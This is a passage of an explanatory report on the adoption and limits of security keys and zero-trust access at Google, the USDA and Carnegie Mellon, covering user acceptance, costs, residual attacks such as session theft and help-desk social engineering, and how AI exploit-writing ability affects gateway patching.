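Doerfler and colleagues tried to measure how well different login checks stop real attackers. They started with Google accounts whose passwords phishers had stolen, found the phishers' attempts to sign in between February and May 2018, and recorded whether the phishers passed the extra check that Google set. This gave them 50,867 checks, and doing the same for 214 accounts that attackers had specifically targeted gave them another 453. The table shows the share of checks that the attackers did not pass, with the margin of error in percentage points.

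| Check | Ordinary phishing | Targeted attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Code from an app | 94% ± 7 | Too few cases |
| Code by text message | 96% ± 1 | 76% ± 6 |
| Prompt on the user's phone | 99% ± 1 | 90% ± 9 |
| Security key | 100% ± 28 | Two attacks, both stopped |

The 100% rate for security keys has a margin of error of 28 points because very few of the phished accounts had a key. The researchers published a rate only where they had at least ten cases, and a margin that wide suggests they had few more than ten.

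The evidence from targeted attacks is even more limited. *New research*, a post on Google's security blog by Thomas and Moscicki (2019), who co-wrote the paper, reported that "zero users that exclusively use security keys" fell victim to targeted phishing during the investigation. But the paper's sample contains only two targeted attacks on accounts with keys. Text-message codes stopped 76 percent of targeted attempts, and an equally effective method would stop both attacks about 58 percent of the time (0.76 × 0.76).

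The study is much more informative about the alternatives to keys. Nearly a quarter of targeted attempts got past a text-message code, and a tenth got past a phone prompt. The main reasons to favour keys are origin binding and incidents such as Cloudflare's, and the 100 percent figure adds little to them.

### Replacing exemptions at the Department of Agriculture

The US Department of Agriculture had a different reason to adopt this kind of login. Most of its more than 130,000 employees used a government smartcard that already resisted phishing, but some could not get or use one. Seasonal workers were not eligible, new staff who were eligible could wait months for a card, and the cards could not survive the decontamination procedures in some laboratories. The department had given people without cards a waiver to log in with a username and password.

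*Phishing-Resistant Multi-Factor Authentication (MFA) Success Story*, published in November 2024 by the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, describes how the department closed this gap. About 40,000 people had registered for FIDO logins by then. Some used hardware security keys, and others used Microsoft's Windows Hello for Business, which keeps the private key in the computer's security chip. CISA does not say how many of them used each method. For the laboratories, the department tested keys that could withstand decontamination.

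The department could move quickly because it had already brought its logins together in a single sign-on system. Adding the new method there protected more than 600 applications without separate work on each. The department also linked the system to its personnel records, so it could issue and withdraw credentials automatically as people joined and left, which was especially useful for seasonal workers. It tried each change on a small group first, preferably one whose work was not critical or whose members could cope with technical problems.

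Google's exceptions to BeyondCorp lasted for years, but the Agriculture Department started from its list of exemptions and built a login for the people on it. The same approach could help any organisation whose main control works for most staff but leaves a hard-to-cover minority using a weaker one.

CISA gives no costs and no count of phishing incidents before or after the change. The title of its shorter account, *USDA Stops Credential Phishing with FIDO Authentication*, therefore goes beyond the evidence. The case shows that a large and varied organisation could introduce these logins, including for people it had exempted before. It is not known whether the department had fewer break-ins as a result.

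### Setup and daily use

People outside Google have had more trouble with security keys, particularly at the start. *A Tale of Two Studies* (Reynolds, Smith and colleagues, 2018) examined setup and daily use separately. Seamons, a co-author, writes in notes on the results, *Yubikey Usability Study*, that most participants easily added a key to a Google account, which had a step-by-step guide. Fewer than half managed to do so with Facebook or Windows 10. The difficulty of setting up the same key could therefore depend on the instructions.

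People usually like security keys better once they have a working one. Farke, Lorenz and colleagues (2020), in *You still use the password after all*, cite several studies with this result, including work by Reynolds and colleagues. They also cite *A Usability Study of Five Two-Factor Authentication Methods*, in which Reese, Smith and colleagues followed 72 people for two weeks and found that logins with a key became faster the longer and more often people used it.

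In Farke and colleagues' own study, keys were optional and participants mostly used their passwords instead. The researchers gave keys to staff at a small German software company and followed eight of them for four weeks. Participants could log in to one of the company's servers with either a key and its PIN or their usual password. They used the key for only 67 of 287 logins, and 21 of those were from one participant's account.

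In most of the other logins, the browser filled in the password automatically, which took as little as one click. Using the key took a click, a PIN and a touch, even when it was already plugged in. One participant complained that in the time it took to use the key, "I could have already bought two pairs of shoes". Setup took five to ten minutes, which put some people off. After the study, four of the eight participants wanted to keep using the key, two did not and two were unsure.

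This study was small, and half the participants used its test server less than the main one, so the exact share of logins means little. But use was clearly low because participants were comparing a key and PIN with a saved password and no second factor. Google employees had already needed a second factor before the keys arrived, so the key replaced an existing chore. Farke and colleagues recommend that organisations make the keys compulsory.

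Lassak, Lindemann and Kowalewski (2025), in *From TOTPs to Security Keys*, tested a more similar change at a medium-sized German IT company. In spring 2024, 34 employees logged in with passwords and one-time passcodes for a week, then with security keys for four weeks. They used a PIN to unlock the key for two of those weeks and a fingerprint for the other two, and the researchers varied the order. The login records gave these average times:

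| Login method | Measured time | Time employees estimated |
|---|---|---|
| Password and one-time passcode | 21.6 seconds | 26.3 seconds |
| Security key with PIN | 19.6 seconds | 14.6 seconds |
| Security key with fingerprint | 16.5 seconds | 11.6 seconds |

The measured differences in speed were not statistically significant. If all three methods were equally fast, differences this large would turn up by chance about 8 percent of the time. Employees nevertheless thought the keys were much faster. The share satisfied with their login rose from 21 percent with passcodes to 59 percent with a PIN-protected key and 70 percent with a fingerprint key.

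The volunteers may have liked the keys more than their colleagues would have, and the researcher who conducted the interviews worked at the company. The records also left out failed key logins, because the operating system handled those before the company's login software could record them. Google's figure of zero failures could have a similar gap.

The three workplace studies are consistent once we account for how people logged in. Google's employees only had to touch a key that was already in place, and they were switching from another USB device. Lassak and colleagues' participants also had to unlock the key, which used up much of the time they saved. Farke and colleagues' participants had to unlock theirs too, but they were comparing it with one-click passwords. A company that requires a PIN for its most sensitive accounts should therefore expect a smaller gain in speed than Google had,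 and perhaps none.

Inconsistent logins caused some of the strongest complaints in Lassak and colleagues' study. Many services were not connected to the company's single sign-on system and still required a password and passcode. Six participants preferred the keys but wanted to return to passcodes everywhere so that they would have only one method to deal with. Google and the Agriculture Department avoided much of this trouble by connecting most of their applications to a central login first.

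Smaller problems were common too. Ten participants disliked having to choose a type of login in a pop-up window each time. Six had too few USB ports, and eight had trouble with the fingerprint sensor. Some had keys with the older USB-A plug and laptops without a matching port. A company can prevent several of these problems by checking its equipment before it orders the keys.

### Lost and forgotten keys

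People often worry more about locking themselves out than about someone else getting in. A webinar summary from Black Hat (2018), a security conference organiser, reports that some of the users whom researchers interviewed opposed keys partly because of this worry. The priority is reasonable for someone with work to do, since a missing key stops them immediately, while a break-in may never happen.

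Lang and colleagues do not report how many keys Google's employees lost. The tiny keys were hard to forget, but an employee who lost a laptop also lost the key in it. Many employees could then log in with their second key, in another computer, and remove the missing one from their account.

Keys that people carry around cause more everyday trouble. Ten of Lassak and colleagues' participants were concerned about moving the key between home and office, and one who forgot it could not open the company's internal website. Only three mentioned theft or loss, probably in part because participants knew that the support desk could restore their access quickly. Some people were also locked out because they set up a fingerprint, stopped using their PIN and soon forgot it, and then needed help to reset the key. The keys in the study erase themselves after eight wrong PIN attempts, which stops a thief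 from guessing the PIN but can also lock out an owner who has forgotten it.

Phones do not entirely avoid the problem. Thomas and Moscicki report that in one experiment, 38 percent of Google users did not have access to their phone when Google asked them to prove who they were.

A company's security also depends on how it handles staff who don't have their key. If the login page offers a one-time passcode to an engineer who left a key at home, an attacker with a fake page can claim to have forgotten the key too, choose the passcode, and relay it as before. Farke and colleagues note that falling back to passwords likewise cancels the key's benefit. A second registered key avoids this weakness, though they regard it as an extra burden for users. If both keys are missing, someone at the company has to verify the identity of whoever is asking, and an attacker may try to deceive that person instead.

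### Cost

The hardware is fairly cheap for a large company. Each key cost Google about as much as the USB passcode device it replaced, but Google spent more overall because it bought a key for every computer. Lang and colleagues judged that faster logins and lower support costs were worth the difference. They found keys on sale to the public for as little as $6 in 2016, and KrebsOnSecurity reported in 2018 that a basic model from Yubico, a leading maker, cost $20. At $20 a key, giving 85,000 employees two keys each would cost $3.4 million, or $40 a person, before any bulk discount.

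Staff time can easily cost more than the keys. If setup took ten minutes for each of 50,000 employees, it would use more than 8,000 working hours. Google would spend those hours once, while its support desk expected to save thousands of hours every year. A company that lets people log in with only a saved password would not make this saving.

Replacing old software can be the largest expense. Lassak and colleagues note that replacing programs that cannot work with the new logins is often costly or infeasible. They also cite a survey of 118 professionals who named high costs, a lack of expertise and the absence of a standard way to recover accounts among the obstacles to using these logins at work. The price of the keys is therefore a poor guide to the cost of requiring them, and neither Google nor CISA has published a full budget that includes replacing old software.

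## Why did staff accept these controls?

Google has published no survey of what its employees thought of BeyondCorp or security keys. Its figures measure what they did, and an employee can use a control every day while resenting it. So we can explain only why staff used these two controls and, as far as outsiders know, mostly did not evade them.

There are five plausible reasons. The new controls may have taken less effort than the old ones, or staff may have had no practical way to avoid them. Service owners and security engineers may have done work that users would otherwise have had to do. Google may have removed the usual motives for workarounds by giving staff time and explanations. Or Google may have been an unusually easy place to introduce such controls.

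All five explanations could be true at once, but it matters which was most important. A company that imposes an awkward control should expect workarounds if Google's staff accepted these controls mainly because they took little effort, but the awkwardness matters much less if staff accepted them mainly because they had to.

### Less effort than before

*The Compliance Budget* (Beautement, Sasse and Wonham, 2008) argues that employees will put only a limited amount of effort into security. The researchers asked 17 employees of two large companies why they did or did not follow security rules. The answers depended mainly on how compliance would help or burden the employee, and on how the employee thought it would affect the company. The paper compares employees' willingness to comply to a financial budget. Retyping a password or waiting for a VPN to connect uses up a little of it, and an employee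 who has none left may skip even a sensible precaution. Interviews with 17 people can show how employees reason about compliance, but they can't measure how much effort employees will accept.

Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, goes further and argues that people are often right to ignore security advice. Suppose an attack hits 1 percent of users each year, and each victim spends ten hours clearing up. The average loss is six minutes per user per year. Even advice that stopped the attack completely would waste time overall if it took more than about a second a day to follow. In general, if the advice lowers a user's yearly chance of becoming a victim by Δp, and an attack costs each victim H, the advice is worthwhile only if:

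*yearly cost of following the advice < Δp × H*

Herley thinks security experts misjudge both the harm users face and the effort it takes to avoid it. They dwell on the worst case, while users care about the average one, and they treat users' time as if it had no value. For example, experts first told people to spot phishing by looking for misspelled names in web addresses. Then attackers began putting the correct name at the start of a longer address, so people had to learn to read addresses from right to left. Yet by Herley's estimate, phishing cost the average American internet user 33 cents a year, and banks usually refunded the money. A security key removes most of the need to check addresses.

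Herley's figures are for consumers, and the trade-off is different at a company. One stolen account at Google could expose far more than its owner would lose, so Google has a strong reason to require a control that employees have little reason to adopt on their own. Google also pays for the time employees spend on it. An extra minute a day for each of 85,000 employees would add up to about 1,400 hours of paid time daily.

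Staff largely chose the new controls while the old ones were still available, as we would expect if they accepted them because they took less effort. When internal websites first became reachable through the access proxy, remote staff could still start the VPN, but Peck and colleagues report that the work of using and supporting it fell immediately. Most employees also had security keys by the end of 2015, over a year before Google required them, and logging in with a key was faster than with a passcode. Neither case proves that low effort was the reason, since Google was promoting the new methods and may have pressed people to switch.

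BeyondCorp also created work. Someone who always worked in a Google office had not needed the VPN, but now had to install updates on time and could lose access because of a clerical error. For that person, the change may have been a net nuisance. Google has not compared office-based staff with those who travelled, which would show how much the saving in effort mattered.

Better evidence of what happens when security slows work down comes from a large multinational company that let researchers interview its staff and promised that nobody would be punished. *“Comply or Die” Is Dead* (Kirlappos, Beautement and Sasse, 2013) and *Learning from “Shadow Security”* (Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse, 2014) appear to draw on largely the same interviews, so they amount to one case. In the 2014 analysis of 118 interviews, 47 employees described security procedures that slowed their main work. Twelve kept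 working files on their laptops because of trouble with the company's VPN.

All 118 of these employees knew that the information they handled was important, and 108 said they actively protected it. Many devised their own precautions, such as copying a file to an unencrypted memory stick and deleting it afterwards, without realising that somebody could recover it. But 19 said they behaved securely because a control took very little effort or came with some other change, such as one employee's upcoming move to an office without assigned desks, where nobody could leave papers out overnight. A key that stays in a laptop's USB port is a similar control, since its owner has to log in anyway.

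### No easy way around

Google made these controls compulsory. Staff needed a security key to log in, and the access proxy applied the company's rules to each request. If compulsion alone explains why staff complied, people should also comply with compulsory controls that make their work harder.

Carnegie Mellon University provides a useful test because its new login added a step to the password login and removed nothing. During the 2016–17 academic year, the university introduced a two-factor system called Duo, which most people used by approving a notification on their phone. Everyone on the payroll, including students with university jobs, had to enrol by April 2017. Enrolment was optional for other students. *It's not actually that horrible* (Colnago, Devlin and colleagues, 2018) analysed more than a million login attempts and two surveys of the university, which received 1,251 responses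 shortly before the deadline and 796 three months after it.

Users found the system annoying but fairly easy to use. About 75 percent of faculty and staff had enrolled by the deadline, compared with about 20 percent of students, and three months later only about half of the students had enrolled. An item in the computing department's news feed had little effect on enrolment, but many more people signed up after the provost, the university's chief academic officer, sent an email about the decision to adopt the system. Compulsion clearly brought in people who would not have volunteered, or at least not so soon.

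Compulsory enrolment caused less resentment than Colnago and colleagues had expected. Before the deadline, they found no link between whether people would probably have to enrol and whether they disliked the system. Afterwards, people who had been required to enrol were more negative than volunteers, especially about how annoying the system was. Their odds of giving a more annoyed answer were 2.4 times as high. If 40 percent of volunteers found the system annoying, for example, about 62 percent of those required to enrol would. The researchers call the differences small, but a gap of that size would be noticeable in an office.

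The comparison has weaknesses. Volunteers probably minded the extra step less to begin with, only about 13 percent of people answered each survey, and few of those who answered had avoided Duo. People who had used the system longer found it, if anything, slightly less easy, so there is little sign that staff would come to like a compulsory control just by using it.

Some students also kept sharing their accounts. Students often let their parents into their university accounts to pay tuition bills, though the university offered separate accounts for this. In the second survey, 15 students said they shared their login details. Duo made sharing harder because the student now had to approve the parent's login. Most of the affected students either arranged a time to do this or found that sharing no longer worked, and three registered the other person's device on their account.

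A written rule is much weaker than a login page that enforces it. Kirlappos, Beautement and Sasse describe a company that said it would instantly dismiss anyone who broke its main security rules. Enforcing this would have meant dismissing half its workforce every month. At the multinational, half of the employees in the interviews they analysed shared passwords so that colleagues could get into systems quickly. That share may be unrepresentative, since the analysis used only some of the interviews, but the reason for sharing is easy to understand. One employee recalled a colleague who used other people's logins for about four months while he waited for his own access, which arrived when he was about to leave the team.

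Technical barriers did not always stop people there either. Fifty-three of the 118 employees said that security had blocked their main task, and 43 described unapproved ways of carrying on. One asked senders to change file extensions to get files past the company's filter. In a separate survey, 1,256 employees considered a team that had a deadline but faced a week's wait for access to some files. The most popular response, chosen by about a third, was to email the restricted files to the whole group, even though the same people rated this as one of the riskiest options. The survey offered only responses that broke the rules, so it shows which workaround people preferred, not how many would have used one.

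Google's controls would block some of these workarounds but not others. Lending a login is much harder when the borrower needs a security key and a managed laptop as well as a password. But an employee who can open a document can still try to send it to a colleague who isn't allowed to see it. Compulsion is therefore a better explanation for why staff used the keys and the proxy than for what they did once logged in.

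This explanation also fits BeyondCorp less well than it fits the keys, because full-time employees could avoid the new network by granting themselves exceptions. The groups that Gonçalves describes were largely people whose tools did not work on that network, as one would expect if staff cared mainly about getting their work done. But employees moved automatically unless they chose an exception, so many may have moved simply because they never got round to objecting.

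### Who did the extra work

When a strict control broke something at Google, the team that ran the affected service often had to deal with it. Google (2019) writes on its security blog that most services needed testing with the access proxy, and that it encouraged their teams to build test versions for this. Most services that had enforced their own access rules also had to be reconfigured to rely on BeyondCorp.

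Some of the repairs were large. Many engineers kept their files in home directories on shared servers, using a protocol that lacked the encryption and authentication BeyondCorp required. Peck and colleagues describe a project that moved these directories to local disks and backed them up automatically to secure cloud storage, so engineers didn't have to find a new place for their files themselves.

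Google's Max Saltonstall told Software Engineering Daily that the whole effort took many years, many teams and "hundreds of person hours". The last figure must be far too low, since a single engineer works that many hours in a few months. Others at Google had to do the work that BeyondCorp spared users.

Google's experience suggests that this work kept staff on the new system. When money for the remaining cases ran short, the number of people on the old network grew, and they moved only after a new team began finding replacements for their tools. This is stronger evidence than a comparison between two companies, because the employer and the control stayed the same. However, the new team also set deadlines, so the move can't be attributed entirely to its help.

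The multinational left much more to its employees. Thirty-eight of the 118 had devised their own workarounds because IT support or access requests were slow. Line managers decided who could see which data, but the three managers in the study had received no security training. Managers were under pressure to keep their teams productive, so they sometimes tolerated the workarounds or used them too.

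### Time and reasons

A grace period is useful when a security rule conflicts with a deadline. Suppose an engineer has a presentation in an hour and the laptop needs a restart to install a minor patch. If the laptop loses access at once, the engineer may borrow a colleague's computer or move the slides to a personal account. If the rule allows a few days, the engineer can install the patch that evening and has no reason to do either. The drawback is that a known flaw stays open for longer, so Google offers this flexibility for non-critical patches.

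King and colleagues preferred thresholds to absolute requirements partly to avoid such workarounds. They also run new controls in a monitoring mode first, and try them on people likely to have trouble. For example, Google might test a USB-auditing program on hardware engineers, who often plug in unusual devices, to find problems that would be rare elsewhere.

Google gave staff reasons for the controls as well as time to adapt. King and colleagues explained which threat each control addressed, and they believe this increased users' understanding and won over other teams, who could see that the security team had no hidden motives. Employees who lost access could look up the cause. These measures are sensible, but the only direct evidence from Google that they worked is its engineers' belief that they did. Google has not published the number of workarounds before and after it introduced grace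 periods or explanations.

At Carnegie Mellon, missing explanations needlessly lowered some people's opinion of Duo and made extra work for others. In the first survey, 20 people complained, unprompted, that Duo could lock students out of their dormitory rooms. Students needed Duo only to set up the phone app that opened their doors, so it should rarely have affected them. In the second survey, about a fifth of respondents were not using an option to skip the second step for 30 days, because they did not know about it.

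Staff also need to be able to report problems and have them acted on. Eight employees of the multinational said nobody acted on the security problems they reported. Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse think this encouraged staff to find their own solutions, and they warn companies not to treat a lack of complaints as proof that a control works. The same caution applies to Google's support figures.

### Google's advantages

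Google had already moved much of its work into the browser, where the access proxy works best. Peck and colleagues call the company "somewhat unique in the industry" in this respect. Google also made the browser, so it could build and install the extension that sent employees' requests to the right place. It built the proxy by adapting the servers that already handled traffic for services such as Google Search. Saltonstall said this gave the team protection against overload "for free". A company that runs mostly on older desktop software would have had to buy or build all of this and repair far more applications.

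These advantages mattered, because Google had the most trouble where it lacked them, which was with programs that did not suit the proxy. Saltonstall acknowledged that few companies could invest as much as Google had, though he was also promoting a Google product as a way for them to adopt the same model with little work.

The shock of Operation Aurora, the 2009 attack on Google, probably helped to secure funding for these controls. In a guide for customers, Google says that it recognised the need for a new approach after the attack and began a "decade-long journey" to zero trust. But the attack explains the commitment of Google's leaders better than the behaviour of its staff. The company roughly doubled in size between 2013 and 2018, so at least about half of its 2018 employees had not been there during the attack. Even the leaders' support for BeyondCorp faded once most people had moved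 to it.

Security keys depend much less on special circumstances than BeyondCorp does. Cloudflare and the US Department of Agriculture also introduced phishing-resistant logins on a large scale, and Carnegie Mellon successfully required a second factor from a varied population of staff and students. All three had a central login system, but none had Google's resources. Google's unusual position is therefore a good reason to doubt that other organizations could adopt BeyondCorp as painlessly, but it gives little reason to doubt that they could adopt security keys.

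The next version of BeyondCorp may be even harder to copy. InfoQ (2026) reports that smaller security teams would struggle with false alarms, auditing and cost. Valente and Zalewski want their proposed system to interrupt people less, but they do not measure how much effort it would save. The system might ask for a selfie to confirm that an administrator is at the keyboard, or treat an administrator's basic questions about a familiar system as a sign that somebody else has taken over the account. Some employees would resent being watched this closely, even if they had to touch their security keys less often.

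### Separating ease from compulsion

Google usually made a control easier and then made it compulsory, while also helping people to switch. Its published results cannot show how much each step contributed. The cases below come closest to separating effort from compulsion:

| | Staff could choose | Staff had to comply |
|---|---|---|
| Less effort than the alternative | Google's access proxy while the VPN was still available: the VPN became much less of a burden | Google's security keys from 2017: no published count of workarounds |
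| More effort than the alternative | Security keys at a small German software company: 67 of 287 logins | Two-factor login at Carnegie Mellon: people enrolled but found it annoying |

The cases differ in too many other ways to settle the question, but they suggest that many people switched because the controls were easy to use. Making them mandatory seems to have brought in the rest and prevented anyone from going back to a weaker login on a busy day. The requirement would probably have led to high use even if the controls had been tiresome, but with more resentment and more attempts to move work to systems that the controls didn't cover.

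Google may already have data on how many employees rejected the new network's rules when they had a choice, and why. Its early plan for BeyondCorp let people whose laptops were testing the rules turn off the blocking.

An experiment could separate the effects of compulsion and effort. A company replacing passcodes could give everyone a security key, then choose teams at random to lose the passcode option immediately while the others kept it for six months. Both groups would have the same key, so any difference in behaviour would come from compulsion. To measure the effect of effort, the company could run a second trial in which everyone had to use a key and half of the teams, chosen at random, also had to enter a PIN at each login.

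Login records alone would not be enough, because everyone required to use a key will appear to comply. The company would also need to count exceptions and shared accounts, look for files leaving by unapproved routes, and let an outside researcher interview staff under a promise that nobody would be punished for what they admitted. Teams that kept their passcodes would remain open to phishing for those six months, so the company should leave its most sensitive accounts out of the first trial.

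## Which attacks and insiders still get through?

Security keys protect against fake login pages, and BeyondCorp blocks unknown computers. An attacker can still steal a session after login, find a weaker way to log in, persuade an employee to grant access, or exploit a flaw in the key or the gateway. An employee who already has access can misuse it without doing any of these things.

### Sessions stolen after the login

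When someone logs in, the website gives the browser a session token, usually in a small file called a cookie. The website then treats anyone who presents the token as that user. A security key protects the login, but it doesn't stop an attacker who has copied the token from the computer from using the session.

Malware can copy the token to an attacker's computer. Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger write in *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials* (2026) that software alone cannot reliably prevent this on any operating system. The browser has to read its own tokens, and malware on a desktop computer can generally read whatever the browser can.

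This happened to CircleCI, which builds and tests software for other companies. SecurityWeek reports that malware reached an engineer's laptop on 16 December 2022 and stole a session that the engineer had opened with two-factor login. CircleCI received its first warning of suspicious activity 13 days later. According to Help Net Security's *CircleCI breach post-mortem* (2023), the engineer's job included creating access tokens for live systems, so the attackers could reach customers' tokens and keys. A security key would not have prevented this, because the engineer's login was genuine.

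BeyondCorp makes a stolen token less useful because the access proxy also requires the laptop's device certificate. If the certificate's private key is stored in a security chip, the thief can't copy it along with the token. But companies use many outside services that accept the token alone.

Device-bound sessions give ordinary websites a similar protection. Monsen and Birgisson, in *Device Bound Session Credentials*, describe how they work:

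1. At login, the browser creates a new key pair, normally in the computer's security chip, and sends the public key to the website.
2. The website issues a session token that soon expires, after ten minutes in their example.
3. When the token expires, the browser holds back its next request and asks for a new one. The website can send a challenge, which the chip signs.
4. The website checks the signature and issues another short-lived token.

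A thief who copies a ten-minute token four minutes after the website issued it can use it for six minutes but can't renew it. This is much safer than letting tokens last all day. Still, a program prepared in advance could download a lot in six minutes, or use an account like the CircleCI engineer's to create other tokens that last longer. Such actions should require a fresh touch of the security key.

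Device-bound sessions also don't stop malware that stays on the laptop, because it can use the chip to sign just as the browser does. Monsen and Birgisson acknowledge this, and want to force attackers to work from the victim's own computer, where the company has a better chance of noticing them.

By late 2026, only some browsers and websites supported the method. Google released it for Chrome on Windows in April, and Google's *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials* (2026) announced in May that it was on by default for Google accounts, with no setting to turn it off. According to Delitz's *Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC) explained* (2025), which a login-software company updated in October 2026, Chrome was still introducing the feature on Macs, and Microsoft had released it in Edge. Apple had announced no version for Safari, and Mozilla, which makes Firefox,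 opposed the standard. Each website also has to add support itself.

If a browser doesn't support device-bound sessions, the session continues with an ordinary token. Helme, in *Device Bound Session Credentials lands in Chrome on macOS*, considers this good for website operators because they can introduce the feature without locking anyone out. But the protection can also disappear without anyone noticing. *Everything I learned shipping Device Bound Session Credentials*, Helme's account of introducing the feature at the monitoring service Report URI, describes two faults that turned protected sessions back into ordinary ones while everything seemed to work. A company that relies on device-bound sessions should therefore check that each session is bound, and refuse unbound ones on its sensitive systems.

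Ackerman and colleagues report a "significant reduction" in session theft where Google uses the method, but they give no figures. They are still working on single sign-on, so that the sessions an employee opens at other services stay tied to the same device as the first login. Until they finish, a company could protect the central login and still have a session stolen at one of the services behind it.

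### Weaker logins and account recovery

A security key gives little protection if the login page also accepts a one-time passcode, because an attacker can steer the victim towards the passcode.

Biometric Update's *Cybersecurity firm flags FIDO authentication downgrade phishing attack risk* describes an attack that researchers at the security company Proofpoint demonstrated in 2025. Their fake login page made the user choose a weaker method than a security key, such as a code from a phone app, and then captured both the code and the session token. Proofpoint had not seen criminals use the technique, perhaps because attackers seldom need it while so many accounts still have no security key. A company can prevent the attack by removing the weaker methods once everyone has a second key.

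An employee who loses both keys has to ask the help desk to restore access, and an impostor can make the same request. In a 2025 lawsuit against Cognizant, the IT company it had hired to run its help desk, the consumer-goods company Clorox alleged that attackers got into its network this way in August 2023. According to the complaint, a caller asked the help desk to reset an employee's password and two-factor login, and the agents agreed without checking who was calling. Clorox put its losses at about $380 million. Cognizant denies responsibility.

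A strong login doesn't protect an account if a stranger can persuade the help desk to replace it over the phone. For ordinary staff, the help desk can call back on a number from the personnel records and ask a manager to confirm the request. For anyone with access to valuable systems, an in-person meeting is worth requiring, even if the employee loses a day's work. BeyondCorp gives some protection because an impostor with a new password and key still needs a managed laptop, but this doesn't help if the help desk will also register a new laptop for them.

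### Permission granted over the phone

In June 2025, attackers copied data from one of Google's databases at Salesforce, whose online software companies use to keep customer records. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Cost of a Call* (2025) describes the attackers' activity as similar to that of a criminal group it calls UNC6040.

The group usually starts by phoning an employee and posing as IT support. According to the FBI, the caller may pretend to be closing a support ticket about a connection problem. The caller directs the employee to the Salesforce page for connecting other programs to the company's data, where the employee enters a code. Entering the code approves a program that the attackers control, often a modified copy of Salesforce's tool for exporting records in bulk. In some cases, the attackers named the program "My Ticket Portal" to match their story.

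The employee can do all this on the real Salesforce site after a valid login, so origin binding doesn't detect the attack. The program also gets its own access and connects directly to Salesforce, so the attackers no longer need the employee's key or laptop.

Google itself lost little. The database held contact details and notes about small and medium businesses, and the attackers retrieved mostly public information before Google cut them off. Google published its warning about the group on 4 June and added news of its own breach two months later. Google does not describe how the attackers got in, so we can't be certain that an employee approved a malicious program. But the breach shows that Google's controls for its internal services did not protect all the data the company kept elsewhere.

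The most useful defense is to let only a few trained administrators approve new programs. Google Threat Intelligence Group also recommends restricting who can export records in bulk and setting alarms for large downloads. In one intrusion, the attackers got only about 10 percent of the data before someone detected them and revoked their access. Google's group also advises companies to refuse connections from unexpected internet addresses. This is compatible with zero trust as long as a familiar address is never enough by itself to grant access.

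Attackers who take over a program that a company has already approved don't need to deceive anyone. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes thieves who stole the access tokens of Drift, a program that many companies had connected to their Salesforce records.

A more roundabout attack in 2026 combined this method with malware. Trend Micro traces it to an infection at Context.ai in about February. The attackers used Context.ai's access tokens for Google Workspace, Google's office software, to get into the internal systems of Vercel, a hosting company. Giving security keys to all of Vercel's employees would not have prevented the first infection, because it happened at another company. But Vercel could control how much access it gave to outside programs. Companies should keep a list of these programs, give each one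 as few permissions as possible, and remove those that nobody uses.

### Flaws in security keys

The login described earlier is secure only if nobody can copy the private key out of the chip. In September 2024, Thomas Roche of the French security company NinjaLab showed in *EUCLEAK* that an attacker could copy it from many YubiKeys, the security keys made by Yubico. The flaw was in a cryptographic library from the chipmaker Infineon. The time taken by one step in computing a signature varied slightly with a secret number. Roche could work out the private key by measuring the chip's electromagnetic emissions during that step.

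To carry out the attack, a thief must get hold of the device, open its casing and measure it with equipment that costs roughly €10,000. The thief may also need the owner's password or PIN. Yubico had already stopped using Infineon's library in new keys in May 2024, but the software on existing keys can't be updated.

For most employees, an affected key is still far safer than a one-time passcode, so going back to passcodes because of this flaw would be a mistake. The risk is greater for people whose access might interest a foreign intelligence service, which could afford the equipment and arrange a few hours alone with a key in a hotel room. Their employer should replace any affected keys they have. It can identify who has one if it recorded the manufacturer's certificate when each person registered a key.

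Attackers can also interfere with the key or browser before the login. Berladskyy and Aßmuth (2026), in *An Analysis of Attack Vectors Against FIDO2 Authentication*, built two such attacks. In one, a corrupted authenticator created private keys that the attacker already knew. In the other, they changed the browser's list of trusted certificate issuers so that it accepted a fake website as real, then intercepted the user's traffic. Both attacks took substantial effort, and the researchers concluded that FIDO2's claimed phishing resistance largely holds.

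Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, makes the broader point that no system is immune if the environment it runs in is compromised. He represents the industry that sells these logins, but he is right. This is a good reason to combine security keys with BeyondCorp's checks on the laptop.

### Flaws in zero-trust gateways

A company that moves its access rules to a gateway must trust the gateway's software. At the DEF CON security conference in August 2025, David Cash and Rich Warren of the security company AmberWolf presented flaws in zero-trust products from Zscaler, Netskope and Check Point.

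Zscaler's servers did not properly check the signature on the message used to confirm a user's identity, so an attacker could get past the login with a forged message. Check Point's software contained a built-in key to a server that held log files from many customers, and some of those files contained login tokens. An attacker could use flaws like these without phishing anyone, no matter how good the customers' security keys were.

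These findings concern commercial products, not Google's own access proxy, but any gateway of this kind has the same weakness in principle. The services behind Google's proxy rely on information that the proxy attaches to each request, so an attacker who controlled the proxy might be able to pose as any user. Services that hold the most valuable data should therefore verify the user again, using software that does not share the gateway's flaws.

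### What better AI hacking changes

Anyone on the internet can reach an access proxy, so an attacker with a working exploit for the proxy could use it without first getting inside the company.

AI models have become much better at writing exploits. In April 2026, the AI company Anthropic released its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations, so that they could secure their software before such abilities spread. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), a review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend. The evidence was less clear on how much the model helped in practice with finding flaws.

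Someone who notices that a gateway does not check a signature, for example, still has to turn that discovery into an attack that works reliably on real systems. If AI has mainly sped up this second step, the most immediate danger to gateways comes from flaws that are already known. When a vendor publishes a patch, attackers can look for the flaw by comparing the old software with the new. Companies used to have some time to install the patch while attackers worked out how to use the flaw, but a capable model could shorten that time considerably.

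Google's grace period for non-critical patches still seems reasonable for laptops, but not for an internet-facing gateway. The gateway's operators should be able to install an urgent patch within hours, and to block access to the affected part until they do.

A company would gain little by going back to a VPN, because a VPN gateway also faces the internet and an intruder who breaks it may reach far more of the network. Google may have some advantage over companies that buy their gateways, because attackers can study a commercial product in private and reuse an exploit against many customers. To attack Google's gateway, they would have to test much of their exploit on Google's live systems, which record each request.

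Defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws first, which was the purpose of Anthropic's restricted release. Their head start was short, because in June 2026 Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public, with safeguards that send some requests to a weaker model. Epoch AI's findings are about software in general and don't measure how many gateways attackers have broken into.

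### The case of Linwei Ding

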